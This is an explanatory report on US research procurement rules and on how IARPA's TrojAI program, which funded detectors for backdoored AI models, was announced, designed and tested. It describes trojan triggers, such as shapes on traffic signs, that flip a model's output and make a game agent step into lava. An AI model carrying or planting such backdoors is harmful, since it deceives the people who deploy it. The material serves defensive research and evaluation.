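DARPA also considered ideas outside these subjects if they promised a decisive advantage in information or computing. A team with a new way to detect poisoned training data could have applied even if no current DARPA program covered that problem. But DARPA excluded research that would mainly bring gradual improvements, and the team couldn't propose work it had already completed or another agency had agreed to fund.

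The rule against requiring comparisons between proposals makes the most sense for an office-wide announcement, where a proposal on trojans might arrive in January and one on financial systems in October. There is no sensible way to rank the two. In a single program like DICE, teams working on the same part of the problem can at least take the same tests later.

An office-wide announcement gives researchers more freedom to choose their problem, but I expect it to be a harder way to win a large award. In a single program, DARPA has already decided the problem is worth solving. Under the office-wide announcement, a team has to persuade DARPA of that, and the cost and scale of its work must fit the office's resources and priorities. DARPA first checks submissions for relevance, and only those that pass get a detailed scientific review.

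DARPA normally doesn't let a company work as a performer while also providing DARPA with technical support services, because this could give it an unfair advantage. DARPA applies the same restriction to national laboratories and similar government-sponsored research centres, which can become performers under the office-wide announcement only by exception. They can instead ask to join the government's side, for example as testers. Los Alamos has roughly this role in IARPA's BENGAL programme.

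### Abstracts, concept papers and amendments

A full proposal takes a lot of work, so many announcements let teams send a short summary first. DARPA calls this an abstract. For the office-wide announcement, it could be up to five pages long and had to cover the goals, technical approach, team, cost, and schedule. Other announcements, including TrojAI's, call a similar document a "concept paper."

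Under the office-wide announcement, teams had to submit an abstract first, and DARPA would review full proposals only from teams it invited after reading their abstracts. It promised to explain its decision to any team it didn't invite. An invitation did not guarantee an award.

For DICE, DARPA strongly encouraged abstracts but didn't require them. They were due on June 30, only 20 days after the announcement appeared. A team that missed that date could still submit a full proposal in August, but would have to write it without knowing whether DARPA liked the idea.

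An agency can change an announcement after publication by issuing an amendment. DARPA's Amendment 01 to DICE, for example, updated only the wording on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Pentagon's scheme for checking that contractors protect sensitive information on their own computers. Such a change can affect who applies, since a small company or a university laboratory may struggle to meet a demanding security standard.

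It is unclear when DARPA made the amendment. Its cover is dated June 10, 2026, the day DARPA posted the announcement. In July the Pentagon, which now also uses the name Department of War, suspended the next phase of the certification scheme, which was due to begin in November. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) required contracting officers to amend open solicitations as soon as practicable. DICE was open until late August. DARPA may have corrected its wording on the day of publication, or made the change after the July order and left the old date on the cover.

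### What the rewrite changed

Koses says the new BAA section keeps the "core substance" of the old one in plainer language. A comparison with *35.016 Broad agency announcement* (2025) mostly supports this, though a few differences go beyond style.

| | Older section, 35.016 | Rewritten section, 35.102 |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Basic and applied research, and development not for a specific system | Same |
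| Statement of purpose | Advancing the state of the art or increasing knowledge | None |
| Deadline | The period in which the agency accepts proposals | The date when proposals are due |
| Optional advertising | Scientific, technical and engineering periodicals | The same periodicals, plus online platforms and communities |
| Review | Expert review, using the criteria in the announcement | Expert review |
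| Selection | Technical merit, importance and funds as the "primary basis" | The same three grounds |

The new wording on deadlines fits an announcement for a single program better than an office-wide one that accepts proposals all year. Still, DARPA's office-wide announcement had a final date, so an agency could probably keep using that format.

The change to the review wording could matter more. The old section expressly required agencies to evaluate proposals by their published criteria. The new one requires agencies to publish criteria and use expert review, but it doesn't expressly require the review to apply those criteria. It would be strange to read this as permission to ignore them, and I doubt the drafters meant it that way.

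### The Pentagon's wider limit

The Pentagon has its own supplement to the FAR, which lets it use BAAs for more kinds of work. Under *235.016 Broad agency announcement*, the older version of the supplement's rule, it can use them for four categories in its research budget:

- basic research
- applied research
- advanced technology development
- advanced component development and prototypes

The last category extends well past the point where the FAR's wording becomes unclear. DARPA could use a BAA to pay for a prototype trojan detector as well as the research behind it. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* keeps the same four categories under a new number, 235.102. It also refers to separate rules on adding options to a BAA contract for the initial production of technology developed under that contract. A team that invented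 a useful detector could therefore sometimes supply the first copies without competing again.

The supplement adjusts the competition rule to match. *206.102 Use of competitive procedures* replaces the FAR's paragraph with one that covers all these science and technology proposals. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 6* keeps this change in the rewritten version. Without the change, the Pentagon could have invited proposals for a prototype through a BAA and then had trouble showing that the award was competitive.

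The supplement applies to the Pentagon and not to IARPA. But the Army Research Office issued TrojAI's announcement for IARPA, and Army contracting officers follow the defence rules. The limits on an IARPA program may therefore depend on which agency handles its contracts.

### Which text applies in December 2026

The rewritten BAA section is in use across much of the government, but it isn't yet part of the permanent regulation. An executive order in April 2025 called for a simpler FAR, and the FAR Council, which maintains it, then published model text for each part. Agencies adopted the text through class deviations, which are agency-wide instructions to depart from the published FAR. GSA did this for Part 35, which covers research contracts, on July 24, 2025. The Pentagon's versions of Part 35 and Part 6 took effect on February 1, 2026.

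Formal rulemaking, in which the public can comment before a rule becomes permanent, began later. The FAR Council released the first proposed rules, including Part 6, on June 23, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. The Council proposed its new Part 35 on September 18 and took comments until October 19, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. At the start of December, Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) page listed no final rules, and the firm still expected a last set of proposals. Wiley also warned there that the proposed rules go further than the model text in places, so the final BAA section could differ from the one agencies use now.

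For now, DARPA must follow both the rewritten section and the Pentagon's supplement, while GSA follows only the rewritten section. Wiley reports that virtually all federal agencies have adopted the model text, so IARPA's parent office probably has too, but I found no published deviation from that office. An agency without a deviation would still be under 35.016.

The rules above apply only to contracts. Grants and cooperative agreements awarded through a BAA follow separate rules, which DARPA's announcements cite alongside the FAR.

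DARPA's DICE announcement still cites 35.016 and 6.102(d)(2), more than four months after the Pentagon told its contracting officers to stop using them, probably because somebody reused an old template. The old and new versions are so similar that the outdated citations are unlikely to have affected the teams that applied.

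## How agencies ask industry for comment before the final announcement

By the time an agency publishes a final BAA, it has largely settled the goals, tests and schedule, so a company that objects to a target should say so earlier. Agencies have five main ways to hear from possible proposers before publication: requests for information, special notices, draft announcements, Proposers' Days and one-on-one meetings. An agency can combine several of these or skip most of them.

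### Requests for information

An agency considering a program on trojans might use a request for information (RFI) to ask which detection methods work on large models, how much a fair test would cost and whether anyone already sells a suitable scanner. Respondents usually send a short paper, which the agency can use to decide whether to start a program and what to ask for.

Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 15 Crosswalk* sets out the old and rewritten rules on early contact with industry. The rewritten rules require every RFI to state that the agency will treat replies only as information and does not intend to pay for them or award a contract based on them. The agency must also protect the replies from unauthorised disclosure. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*, says the rewrite deletes the standard provision that agencies used to insert in RFIs because the new section already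 covers its content.

A company's reply to a request for information (RFI) can also weaken the case for funding a program. Agencies must buy commercial products where practicable, so if a company shows that it already sells a suitable scanner, the agency has less reason to fund research into one. IARPA issued an RFI on language models some months before it drafted BENGAL, and DARPA used one for AI Forge.

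The rewritten rules also describe a notice inviting short submissions. The agency assesses them against published criteria and tells each respondent in writing whether it looks like a viable competitor. Even if the answer is no, the respondent can still compete. This process resembles the abstract stage in DICE, but it comes before the solicitation.

### Special notices

A special notice is a general-purpose notice on SAM.gov. *15.201 Exchanges with industry before receipt of proposals* (2026), the older FAR section on early contact, allows agencies to use one to publicise a planned purchase or ask industry for information. DARPA often uses special notices to announce Proposers' Days.

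Depending on the notice, a company may register for an event, ask for a meeting or answer a list of questions. The agency uses the replies to plan the event or the program. It promises very little in return and can still change or cancel the program.

### Draft announcements

A draft BAA shows possible proposers most of what they will have to respond to, including the research goals, the tests and the schedule. Proposers send comments and questions by a deadline, and the agency decides what to change. It doesn't have to answer each comment or explain why it rejected one. Federal rulemaking is different. When the government changed the FAR's wording on talks with industry in 2022, it published a topic-by-topic response to the comments.

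Draft BAAs are optional. The rewritten FAR encourages agencies to release draft requests for proposals, the equivalent in ordinary purchasing, but its sections on early contact and BAAs do not mention draft BAAs. Many programs go straight to a final announcement. DARPA posted the DICE announcement only twelve days after the program's Proposers' Day, which would have left little time to comment on a draft.

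IARPA published drafts for SAILS, TrojAI and BENGAL. It released BENGAL's final announcement four weeks after the draft technical description, which is enough time to fix a badly worded test but probably not to redesign a program.

### Proposers' Days

At a Proposers' Day, program managers present their plans and outline the upcoming BAA, as MeriTalk reported before the joint event for TrojAI and SAILS. IARPA held that event in Washington and offered a webcast.

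A good question may lead the program manager to clarify the text, though the agency doesn't promise to act on the comments it receives. Under the older rule, the agency should give the conference materials to any potential proposer who asks for them, so that missing the event is less of a disadvantage.

How much attendees can influence the final announcement depends partly on how long after the Proposers' Day it is published. TrojAI's came about nine weeks later. DICE's came only twelve days later, so the agency had probably finished most of the text before anyone in the audience spoke.

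### One-on-one meetings

In a one-on-one meeting, a company describes its idea to the program manager and asks whether it fits the planned program. The manager may learn that a target is too easy or that nobody can meet it. The older rule lists these meetings as acceptable and says the contracting officer should take part if the conversation is substantially about contract terms.

The Army's supplement to the FAR, *Subpart 5115.2*, tells officials to start talking to industry before they draft any solicitation. It also requires them to protect any intellectual property that comes up, using non-disclosure agreements where applicable. This could matter for an IARPA program if the Army handles the solicitation, as it did for TrojAI.

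Companies can also ask for a meeting about something they have developed with their own money. Under the rewritten Part 35 in *FAR Overhaul*, officials should be willing to meet, but they must tell the company that the discussion creates no obligation for the government. Under the same rule, direct negotiation without competition may be appropriate. A company with a new detector might get further by asking for a meeting than by answering an RFI, although most proposers should expect to compete.

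### What an agency may tell one company

Private meetings raise a fairness problem. Section 15.201 encourages contact between agencies and industry from when an agency identifies a need until it receives proposals, and agencies can discuss their general needs with anyone at any time. But if an agency gives one potential proposer specific information that a company would need to prepare a proposal, it must make that information public as soon as practicable and no later than its next general release of information.

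Suppose a program manager tells one company that all the test models will be language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The company could start building a suitable detector weeks before its rivals, so the agency must publish the limit. The agency would not need to publish a general remark, such as that analysts increasingly use language models.

The older section also protects companies that ask revealing questions. An agency must not disclose information it gave a company on request if doing so would expose the company's confidential business strategy. For example, a company might ask whether its detector may work on encrypted weights. Publishing the exchange could reveal what the company is building, but its rivals may need the same answer. The agency could instead publish a general rule on how detectors may read a model, without repeating the question.

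The rewritten section, 15.101, differs from the older one on several of these points:

| | Older section, 15.201 | Rewritten section, 15.101 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft requests for proposals | One of nine suggested techniques | Agencies "are encouraged" to release them |
| Proposal information given to one company | Agency must publish it | Agency should publish it |
| Answers that would reveal a company's strategy | Agency must not disclose them | No specific sentence |
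| Replies to an RFI | No specific duty to protect them | Agency must protect them |
| Contact after the final solicitation | Must go through the contracting officer | No specific sentence |

The change from "must" to "should" could make it harder for a company to complain that a rival got a head start. But the rewritten market research rules in *FAR Overhaul* still require agencies to avoid giving particular firms an unfair competitive advantage, and procurement integrity laws still apply. The missing sentence about strategy seems more important for companies that comment on a draft or ask questions in a meeting, because the new duty to protect replies covers only RFIs.

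Once a solicitation is open, agencies often answer questions in public, as DARPA did for SABER.

### Two openings in the rules for research contracts

The rewritten Part 35 adds two provisions specifically for research. Paragraph 35.101(h) tells contracting officers to make sure possible proposers fully understand the work. If the requirements are complex, officers should also let proposers comment on the details of the work statement, the contract schedule and any related specifications. Proposers can comment at a conference before proposals are due.

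This paragraph doesn't fit BAAs well, because it belongs to the section on ordinary research solicitations. An agency could sensibly apply the same idea to a BAA's test plan, which may be just as complex, but a company would struggle to argue that it had a right to comment.

Paragraph 35.101(k) suits early research better. It lets the government look for existing ideas or earlier work in a field by issuing an "exploratory request," which in practice is very close to an RFI. The request must clearly state that it does not obligate the government or signal a firm intention to award a contract. An agency could use one to ask who has tried to remove trojans from language models and what went wrong, before deciding whether the problem deserves a program.

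### Where the overhaul has moved the rules

The rules on early contact with industry are changing for the second time in about a year. GSA's buyers have used section 15.101 instead of 15.201 since November 3, 2025, and DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for the Pentagon's buyers, also describes the rewritten version. Section 15.201 was still in the published FAR in March 2026.

In June 2026 the FAR Council proposed moving the rules again, this time to Part 7, which covers acquisition planning. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) explains that the new Part 7 would also cover market research, leaving Part 10 empty. Part 7's section on industry would still encourage draft requests for proposals and RFIs, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*. The Council proposed new versions of Parts 15 and 35 in September, so the two research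 provisions could also change.

Market research means finding out what is available before buying. Agencies must do it before they write new requirements, but Washington Technology's *Rewrite of market research rules aims to give agencies more flexibility* (2025) reports that the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) no longer lists techniques they must use or consider. Koses suggests a "reverse industry day", at which companies explain their field and its commercial practices to officials.

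### Why officials may still avoid these conversations

Officials have been allowed to talk to industry for years, but some are reluctant to do so. In 2015 Congress ordered the FAR's drafters to make clear that officials may have constructive exchanges with companies, but the final rule did not come until December 2022. Inside Government Contracts' *New FAR Provision Aims to Encourage Communication Between Government and Industry* (2022) quotes the rule's instruction that the government "must not hesitate to communicate with industry as early as possible".

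*Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2022), the rule's official notice in the Federal Register, summarises comments from 19 respondents. Several thought contracting officers kept quiet because they feared saying something inappropriate or provoking a bid protest, a formal challenge to how an agency runs a competition. One asked that officers who talk to industry be protected from protests. Another doubted that many officers read that part of the FAR.

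The drafters did not add the protection. They replied that the new encouragement would reassure nervous officers, and stressed that the rule was "not a mandate". That answer seems weak, since officers still break no rule by saying nothing to industry and may face a protest if they say too much to a single company. Agencies have tried to address the problem through guidance. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *CFO Vendor Communication Plan* lists common misconceptions that stop officials from using the freedom they already have.

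### What a useful comment contains

A useful comment identifies a specific passage, explains the problem it would cause and suggests replacement wording. It should also describe the drawbacks of the change.

Suppose a draft BAA asks for software that catches at least 90% of tampered models and wrongly flags no more than 5% of clean ones. The agency plans to test it on 100 models of each kind. A detector that just meets both targets would flag 90 tampered models and 5 clean ones, so about 95% of its warnings would be correct.

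A small company points out that tampered models are much rarer in real life. If an agency screens 1,000 models and 10 of them are tampered with, the same detector catches 9 but flags about 50 clean models. Only about 15% of its warnings are correct, so analysts may soon ignore them. The company suggests lowering the limit on false alarms from 5% to 0.5%. The detector would then flag about 5 clean models, and about 64% of its warnings would be correct.

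The company also explains that 100 clean models are too few to test the new limit. The test team would have to run a detector on about 600 clean models with no false alarms to be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate was below 0.5%. Building those models costs money, so the company suggests keeping the 5% limit in the first phase and using the stricter one in the second.

The program manager can check this arithmetic in a few minutes and paste in the new wording. A comment that only called the target "unrealistic" would be much less helpful. The company may have a detector that rarely raises false alarms, in which case the change would help it win. The arithmetic would still be correct, but the program manager would have a reason to ask what other teams think.

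Companies can also comment on contract terms. If a draft gives the government unlimited rights in all the software a team delivers, a company that plans to include its existing scanning engine might object that the agency could pass the engine to competitors. The company could ask the agency to limit the clause to software written with program money. It should also say whether it would still compete if the clause stayed, so that the agency knows whether it would lose a bidder.

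### Why a company might hold back

Writing comments takes skilled people's time, and agencies don't pay for it. A better test also helps every proposer, including those who sent no comments. When agencies do market research, they must not ask possible suppliers for more than the minimum information they need, which limits the burden.

The larger worry is probably that an agency may keep a comment secret but still adopt its idea in the final announcement, where every competitor can read it. Confidentiality rules can't do much about this. A company can reduce the risk by describing the problem and leaving out its solution. In the example above, the company criticised the limit on false alarms without revealing how its detector worked.

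If a company needs to include sensitive details, it should mark them as proprietary and keep them separate from the rest. Federal employees can face criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets without authority. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, has an exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

Proposals generally get stronger protection because a separate law exempts them from such requests. Hogan Lovells notes that they would keep this exemption under the proposed FAR rules even if the agency disputed the company's markings. A comment on a draft is not a proposal, so the commenter would normally have to rely on the general exemption.

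The proposed rules would also make it harder for an official to ignore a proprietary marking. The contracting officer would have to tell the company and let it justify the marking in writing. If the officer still disagreed, overriding the marking would require a written decision and approval from a more senior official.

### When helping the agency can bar a company from competing

A company has an organisational conflict of interest when its other work or relationships could bias its advice to the government or give it an unfair advantage in a competition. Before a solicitation, the danger is that a company will write requirements that only its own product can meet. Subpart 9.5 of the older FAR therefore generally bars a company from supplying the resulting system or services if it prepared the work statement for a competition, helped to prepare it, or provided material that led "directly,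 predictably, and without delay" to it.

An agency might hire a consultancy to design the tests for a trojan-detection program. The consultancy could choose triggers that its own detector finds easily, and it would know the test plan months before anyone else. The agency would normally have to bar the consultancy from competing or remove the conflict another way.

Commenting on a draft doesn't normally disqualify a company, because the agency writes the requirements, invites everyone to comment and decides which suggestions to use. The older FAR also makes an exception when more than one contractor has helped prepare a work statement, so it is hard to treat one reply among many as disqualifying. A BAA also usually has no common work statement that a company could slant in its own favor.

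The risk grows if a company works privately with the agency and supplies whole passages that the agency copies into the final text. Such a company should ask the contracting officer early whether it can still compete, and keep a record of what it sent.

Government-sponsored research centres can rarely compete, but they may reply to RFIs unless their sponsoring agency forbids it. An agency can therefore get technical advice from a laboratory that doesn't expect to bid.

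## TrojAI: from the draft announcement to the final one

IARPA released a draft TrojAI announcement for comment in December 2018 and held a Proposers' Day the following February, giving industry two chances to influence the program. The final announcement came out nearly five months after the draft, compared with four weeks for BENGAL, so IARPA had time to make large changes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
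| December 7, 2018 | IARPA posts the draft |
| January 4, 2019 | Comments due |
| February 26 | Proposers' Day, shared with SAILS |
| May 2 | Final announcement |
| May 31 | Concept papers due |
| June 10 | Planned date for inviting full proposals |
| July 25 | Full proposals due |
| September 1 | Planned selection of the winners |

The proposal deadline came twelve weeks after the final announcement, but a team had only four weeks to write a concept paper and, if invited, about six more to write the full proposal.

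### The terms of the draft

Intelligence Community News' *IARPA seeks industry input on TrojAI BAA* reproduces the notice that came with the draft. IARPA asked for comments, questions and suggested changes in a set format, and said it was not requesting proposals and would not evaluate any. It would consider all the input when it wrote the final announcement, but it did not expect to publish replies. It also warned that the text might change because of "other considerations".

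These terms make it very hard to trace the effect of a comment. A company that found its suggestion in the final text couldn't tell whether the idea came from its letter, someone else's letter, or IARPA's own staff. Outsiders know even less, since there seems to be no public collection of the comments.

IARPA received feedback and suggested changes from the private sector through the end of February, almost eight weeks after the deadline, according to Federal News Network's *IARPA working on ways to protect AI training data from malicious tampering* (2019). IARPA may have accepted late comments, or the feedback may include questions from the Proposers' Day. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA announces Proposers’ Day for SAILS, TrojAI* (2019) reports that people could also email questions for that event. Federal News Network doesn't report how many organisations commented or what they wanted.

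In the program's own history, Reese and colleagues begin with the Proposers' Day, where they say IARPA first announced the program to potential performers. They do not mention the draft, which had been public for eleven weeks by then, or the comments on it.

### Comparing the two texts

The comparison below sets the final text, the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), against passages from the draft that trade publications quoted or paraphrased at the time. A difference between a quoted draft passage and the final text is good evidence of a change. Reporters mostly quoted the opening explanation of what a trojan is and had little reason to describe the rules for team meetings, so a rule's absence from the coverage is only weak evidence that the draft lacked it.

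| Subject | Draft, as reported | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious defences | Protect the training data; clean the training data | The same two, plus protecting the trained model |
| Reason for inspecting finished models | Nobody can secure the whole training process | The same, plus the risk of getting a model from an untrustworthy source |
| Speed | About 1,000 models a day | 100 models in 24 hours at first, probably 1,000 later |
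| Issuer | IARPA | Army Research Office, in partnership with IARPA |
| Concept papers | No mention | Compulsory |
| Performers working as one team | No mention | Expected of everyone |

FedScoop's *Intelligence agency wants software to thwart AI trojan attacks* quotes the draft's two "obvious defenses", cybersecurity to protect the training data and data cleaning to make sure it was accurate. The final text adds a third defence, protecting the trained model from further tampering, because clean training data doesn't stop an attacker from editing a model's weights. Nothing public ties the addition to industry. A security company could easily have suggested it in a comment, but so could anyone at IARPA or the Army Research Office.

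The draft, as FedTech's *Intelligence Community Searches for Ways to Protect AI from Tampering* (2019) quotes it, goes straight from the weakness of the training process to the program's focus on an AI that is "already trained". Between these two points, the final text adds that users may get their models from vendors or public repositories that are "malicious, compromised or incompetent", and that somebody could alter a model in storage or on its way to the user. It also changes the program's focus to a complete AI "already in the would-be users' hands".

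FedTech may have skipped some sentences of the draft without marking the cut, but the new wording of the focus suggests that someone rewrote this passage. The new wording and the third defence both deal with what can happen to a model after training, so the two changes may have come from a single round of editing. Companies that sell or host models know this risk well, so an industry comment is a plausible source, though there is no record of one.

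Smaller differences in wording mean very little. IARPA wrote in its December notice that a sticky note could cause a car to run through a stop sign. In January it wrote more carefully that the note could make the AI misread the sign, "potentially leading the car to run through" it. By May it had returned to the simpler December wording.

Nextgov's *IARPA Is Trying Keep Adversaries From Corrupting AI Tools* (2018) reported that the software would have to scan roughly 1,000 AI systems a day with no human interaction. The final text starts at 100 a day. IARPA may have lowered the number because companies thought 1,000 was too hard. But the draft may have had an easier first stage that Nextgov left out, in which case nothing changed. No published comment or reply mentions the figure.

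The announcement's number changed from an IARPA one in the draft, IARPA-BAA-19-03, to an Army one in the final version, W911NF-19-S-0012. The Army's contracting staff now handled the applications, and the final announcement described the work as basic research, for which a university could request a grant. A plausible reason for the switch is the Army Research Office's experience with university research. Industry comments are an unlikely reason, because the switch is mainly an administrative matter between two agencies. Neither agency seems to have explained the decision publicly.

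It isn't possible to tell whether the concept paper stage was new. In December, IARPA posted only the "Funding Opportunity Description", the technical part of an announcement. The final document puts the instructions for applicants in separate sections, so people who read the draft may never have seen the planned application process.

A small clue in the final announcement suggests that the stage came from the Army. The announcement almost always uses the term "concept paper", but a passage on conflicts of interest mentions preparing "a white paper or proposal". This looks like a leftover from a standard Army text that already had a preliminary paper under another name. Companies might well have asked for the stage because it saves applicants work, but nothing shows that they did.

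**The performer team.** The missing coverage is slightly more informative here, because a rule about how performers work together would belong in the technical description that IARPA did post. Still, it is the sort of detail a reporter would leave out. The January notice mentions only "performers", which doesn't settle the matter. The final text states twice, in almost the same words, that awardees are not competing against each other. Somebody may have added this late, or perhaps nobody edited the document closely. There is no sign that a commenter suggested it.

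### What the software had to do

IARPA wanted software that would read in an AI model and give the probability that it contained a trojan. The software would get the model's weights, its architecture (how its parts connect), its source code and the compiled program. IARPA meant this to match what a customer who had bought or commissioned the model might have. The software could also run the model, and it might get a few ordinary inputs, but none containing the trojan's trigger.

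Researchers had already published several ways to find trojans, but each needed something that TrojAI's performers wouldn't have. One looked for odd clusters in the training data. Another checked whether an input contained a trigger, which works only if the user already has a suspicious input. A third searched for small changes to an image that switched the model's answer. This method was closer to what IARPA wanted, but it had worked only for triggers at a fixed place in the picture, such as a square in the lower left corner, whereas a sticky note on a real stop sign appears in a different place in every photograph, often at an angle or in poor light.

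The agencies ruled out several approaches:

- Performers could not use the training data or the records of how training went. A customer often has neither.
- No person could help with the decision during a test. Performers could still use human judgement while they developed the software.
- The software could not simply try every possible trigger. The test team would make the number of possibilities too large for this anyway. A search that used clues from the model to narrow them down was acceptable.
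- The software could not compare a model with a copy known to be clean.
- A method could not depend on knowing how the attacker had planted the trojan.

Performers were also not supposed to invent new attacks, a limit that DARPA set in GARD as well. But if anyone else published an attack, even one designed to evade detection, the test team could add it to the tests. This made the tests somewhat less predictable than a fixed list of attacks.

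Accidental flaws were a harder problem, because a detector could mistake one in a clean model for a trojan. The agencies planned to train the test models with the latest methods for preventing such flaws. They also set a minimum size for triggers and required them to work from different angles and in different light. In the first stage, a trigger had to make the model give the same wrong answer for every kind of image, which an accidental flaw is less likely to do. The agencies still expected some false alarms.

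Each performer had to deliver its software in a container, a package with everything a program needs to run, so that the test team could use it on its own machines. Route Fifty's *Identifying Trojans in AI* (2019) noted that IARPA also wanted the source code in a public repository, with a licence that let anyone use it. Most university groups would have found this easy to accept, but a company with a commercial scanner had more reason to hesitate, because it might have had to publish any part of the scanner that it used.

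### The planned tests

In the first stage, the test team would publish about 1,000 reference models, half of them with trojans, and reveal which were which. Performers could study these for as long as they liked. Their software would then have 24 hours to assess 100 hidden models, also half with trojans, on a machine with one graphics processor. That is about 14 minutes per model if the software assesses them one at a time, or less than a minute and a half with the 1,000 models the agencies expected to use later.

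The software had to assess each model separately, without using information from the other hidden models. For example, it couldn't check whether one model's weights were much larger than the rest.

The first models would sort small images into five classes, much as a car's software sorts traffic signs. Each trigger would be a shape of a single colour with up to 12 sides, somewhere on the object in the picture, covering between 2% and 25% of the object's surface. The announcement gave six examples of how the tests might get harder:

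| Stage | Public reference models | Hidden test models | Sample inputs per class | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000, 50% with trojans | 100, 50% with trojans | 100 | Images, 5 classes |
| 2 | 1,000, 2% with trojans | 1,000, 2% with trojans | 2 | Images, 5 classes |
| 3 | 3, all clean | 1,000, 50% with trojans | 1 | Images, 5 classes |
| 4 | 1,000, 50% with trojans | 1,000, 50% with trojans | 1 for most, 0 for some | 10 classes |
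| 5 | 1,000, 2% with trojans | 1,000, 2% with trojans | 5 | Audio, 5 classes |
| 6 | 1,000, 2% with trojans | 1,000, 2% with trojans | 5 | Text, 5 classes |

Stage 3 would be especially hard for a detector that learns from examples, because it would have no examples of tampered models. The stages with 2% tampered models are closer to real life, where most models are presumably clean.

These were only examples. The agencies would set the details of each stage during the program, depending on what the performers could do by then. The whole team would move to the next stage once it had met the current stage's target, and the number of stages was not fixed. Performers could submit software for testing as often as once a week, and everyone on the team would see the results immediately.

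So a company that objected to one of these numbers would have been contesting something IARPA could change later anyway. The performers could probably influence the tests more than people who had commented on the draft, because the agencies would be watching the performers' results every week.

### The log score

The test team would measure accuracy with the log score, which takes into account how confident the software is as well as whether it is right. For one model, the score is

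−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the model has a trojan and 0 if it doesn't, p is the probability of a trojan that the software gives, and ln is the natural logarithm. A lower score is better, and a perfect one is 0.

If the software gives a probability of 0.9 and the model has a trojan, y is 1 and the second half of the formula disappears. The score is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. If the model is clean, the first half disappears and the score is −ln 0.1, or 2.303. Software that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693 on every model.

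The target for each stage was an average score halfway between what guessing would earn and a perfect one. With equal numbers of clean and tampered models, that was 0.347.

Whether a detector meets that target depends much on its confidence. A detector that classifies 90 of the 100 test models correctly has an average score of 0.325 and meets the target if it gives each answer a probability of 90%. If it gives each answer 99%, its average is 0.470 and it fails. A detector that assigns 100% to even one wrong answer gets an infinite score. Over many models, the best strategy is to report honest probabilities, which is why statisticians call this a proper scoring rule.

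This helps an agency decide whether to deploy a model, since a warning with a 55% probability calls for a different response from one with 99%. The log score is also a better measure than a simple count of right answers when trojans are rare. If only 2% of the models have trojans, software that labels every model clean is right 98% of the time but detects no trojans. Under the log score, software that gives every model a 2% probability scores 0.098, which the agencies treated as guessing, and the target was 0.049.

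An average log score doesn't directly show how many tampered models a detector misses or how many clean ones it wrongly flags. A buyer would want both numbers, but the announcement set no separate limit on either.

### Why invited teams saw one another's ideas

A concept paper could have at most six pages, with three for the technical idea and one each for the cover, staff and budget. A government panel would rank the papers and invite the best teams to write full proposals. Under an unusual rule reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *Army posts TrojAI program information*, every invited team would receive the other invited teams' contact details and concept papers, without the budget pages.

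This would be strange in an ordinary competition, because a team could read its rivals' ideas six weeks before its own proposal was due. In the same announcement, the U.S. Army Research Office described proposals as "sensitive, competitive information" that the agencies would disclose only for evaluation. It also told applicants to leave proprietary data out of their concept papers.

The stated purpose was to help organisations that might want to submit a joint proposal. For example, a group that could search for triggers could find one that could analyse weights before either had written a full proposal. Leaving out the budgets let teams compare ideas without seeing one another's prices.

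The rule also makes sense given how the agencies planned to run the program. They would choose awardees partly by how well their contributions fitted together, and a team could propose a tool that didn't detect trojans itself, as long as it helped others detect them. After the awards, everyone would join a weekly call and share a chat workspace, whose records IARPA planned to publish when the program ended. Teams that would have to share their work in a few months had less to lose by sharing a three-page summary beforehand.

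TrojAI was also small. Across all the awards, the agencies expected to support 8 to 10 senior researchers, each for a fifth of their time, along with 16 to 20 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers a year. The senior researchers' time adds up to about two full-time positions, so having several teams solve the same problem separately would have been wasteful.

The risk was greater for companies, though. A university group usually publishes its ideas anyway, while a company might worry that three pages on its detection method would help competitors. If it left out important details, the panel might rank its paper lower and not invite it. Teams that the panel turned down wouldn't have their papers shared, but they wouldn't get formal feedback either.

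It is unclear whether the exchange brought any teams together. SRI International's team eventually included researchers from Boston University and Stony Brook University, according to Reese and colleagues, but research groups often form such partnerships without an agency's help.

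## TrojAI: what the funded program did and how it changed

IARPA chose four organisations to lead the research: ARM, a chip designer; the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), a non-profit laboratory in California; Peraton, a defence contractor; and SRI International. All but ICSI worked with universities, and Peraton's partners at Purdue University built many of the most accurate detectors. NIST ran the tests. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories made up the rest of the test and evaluation team.

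The original plan was two years of work, starting with small image classifiers. The last set of test models dates from December 2024, and by then the program had also covered text, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models.

### How the rounds ran

As planned, the test team published some of each round's models with the answers and kept others hidden for scoring. It usually held back a third group to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the scored models through repeated submissions.

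Performers uploaded their software, and NIST ran it on machines cut off from the internet and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit about every twelve hours, rather than once a week as promised in the announcement. NIST never released the hidden models, because someone studying a model's answers might spot a trojan that the software had missed. For official results, the software also had to be able to retrain itself on a new collection of models, so that it would be useful after the round ended.

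### From traffic signs to language models

The first round, in June 2020, closely matched the first stage in the announcement. The program moved to text in March 2021, with models that classified passages as positive or negative. The announcement had listed text and audio as possible later stages, but no round covered audio.

IARPA extended the program in 2022, adding more kinds of AI and a second phase on removing trojans. In the object-detection rounds, a trigger could make a model miss one zebra in a herd while still detecting the others. In a 2023 round, a software agent learned to cross a grid to a green square without touching lava, but it moved into the lava when the trigger appeared.

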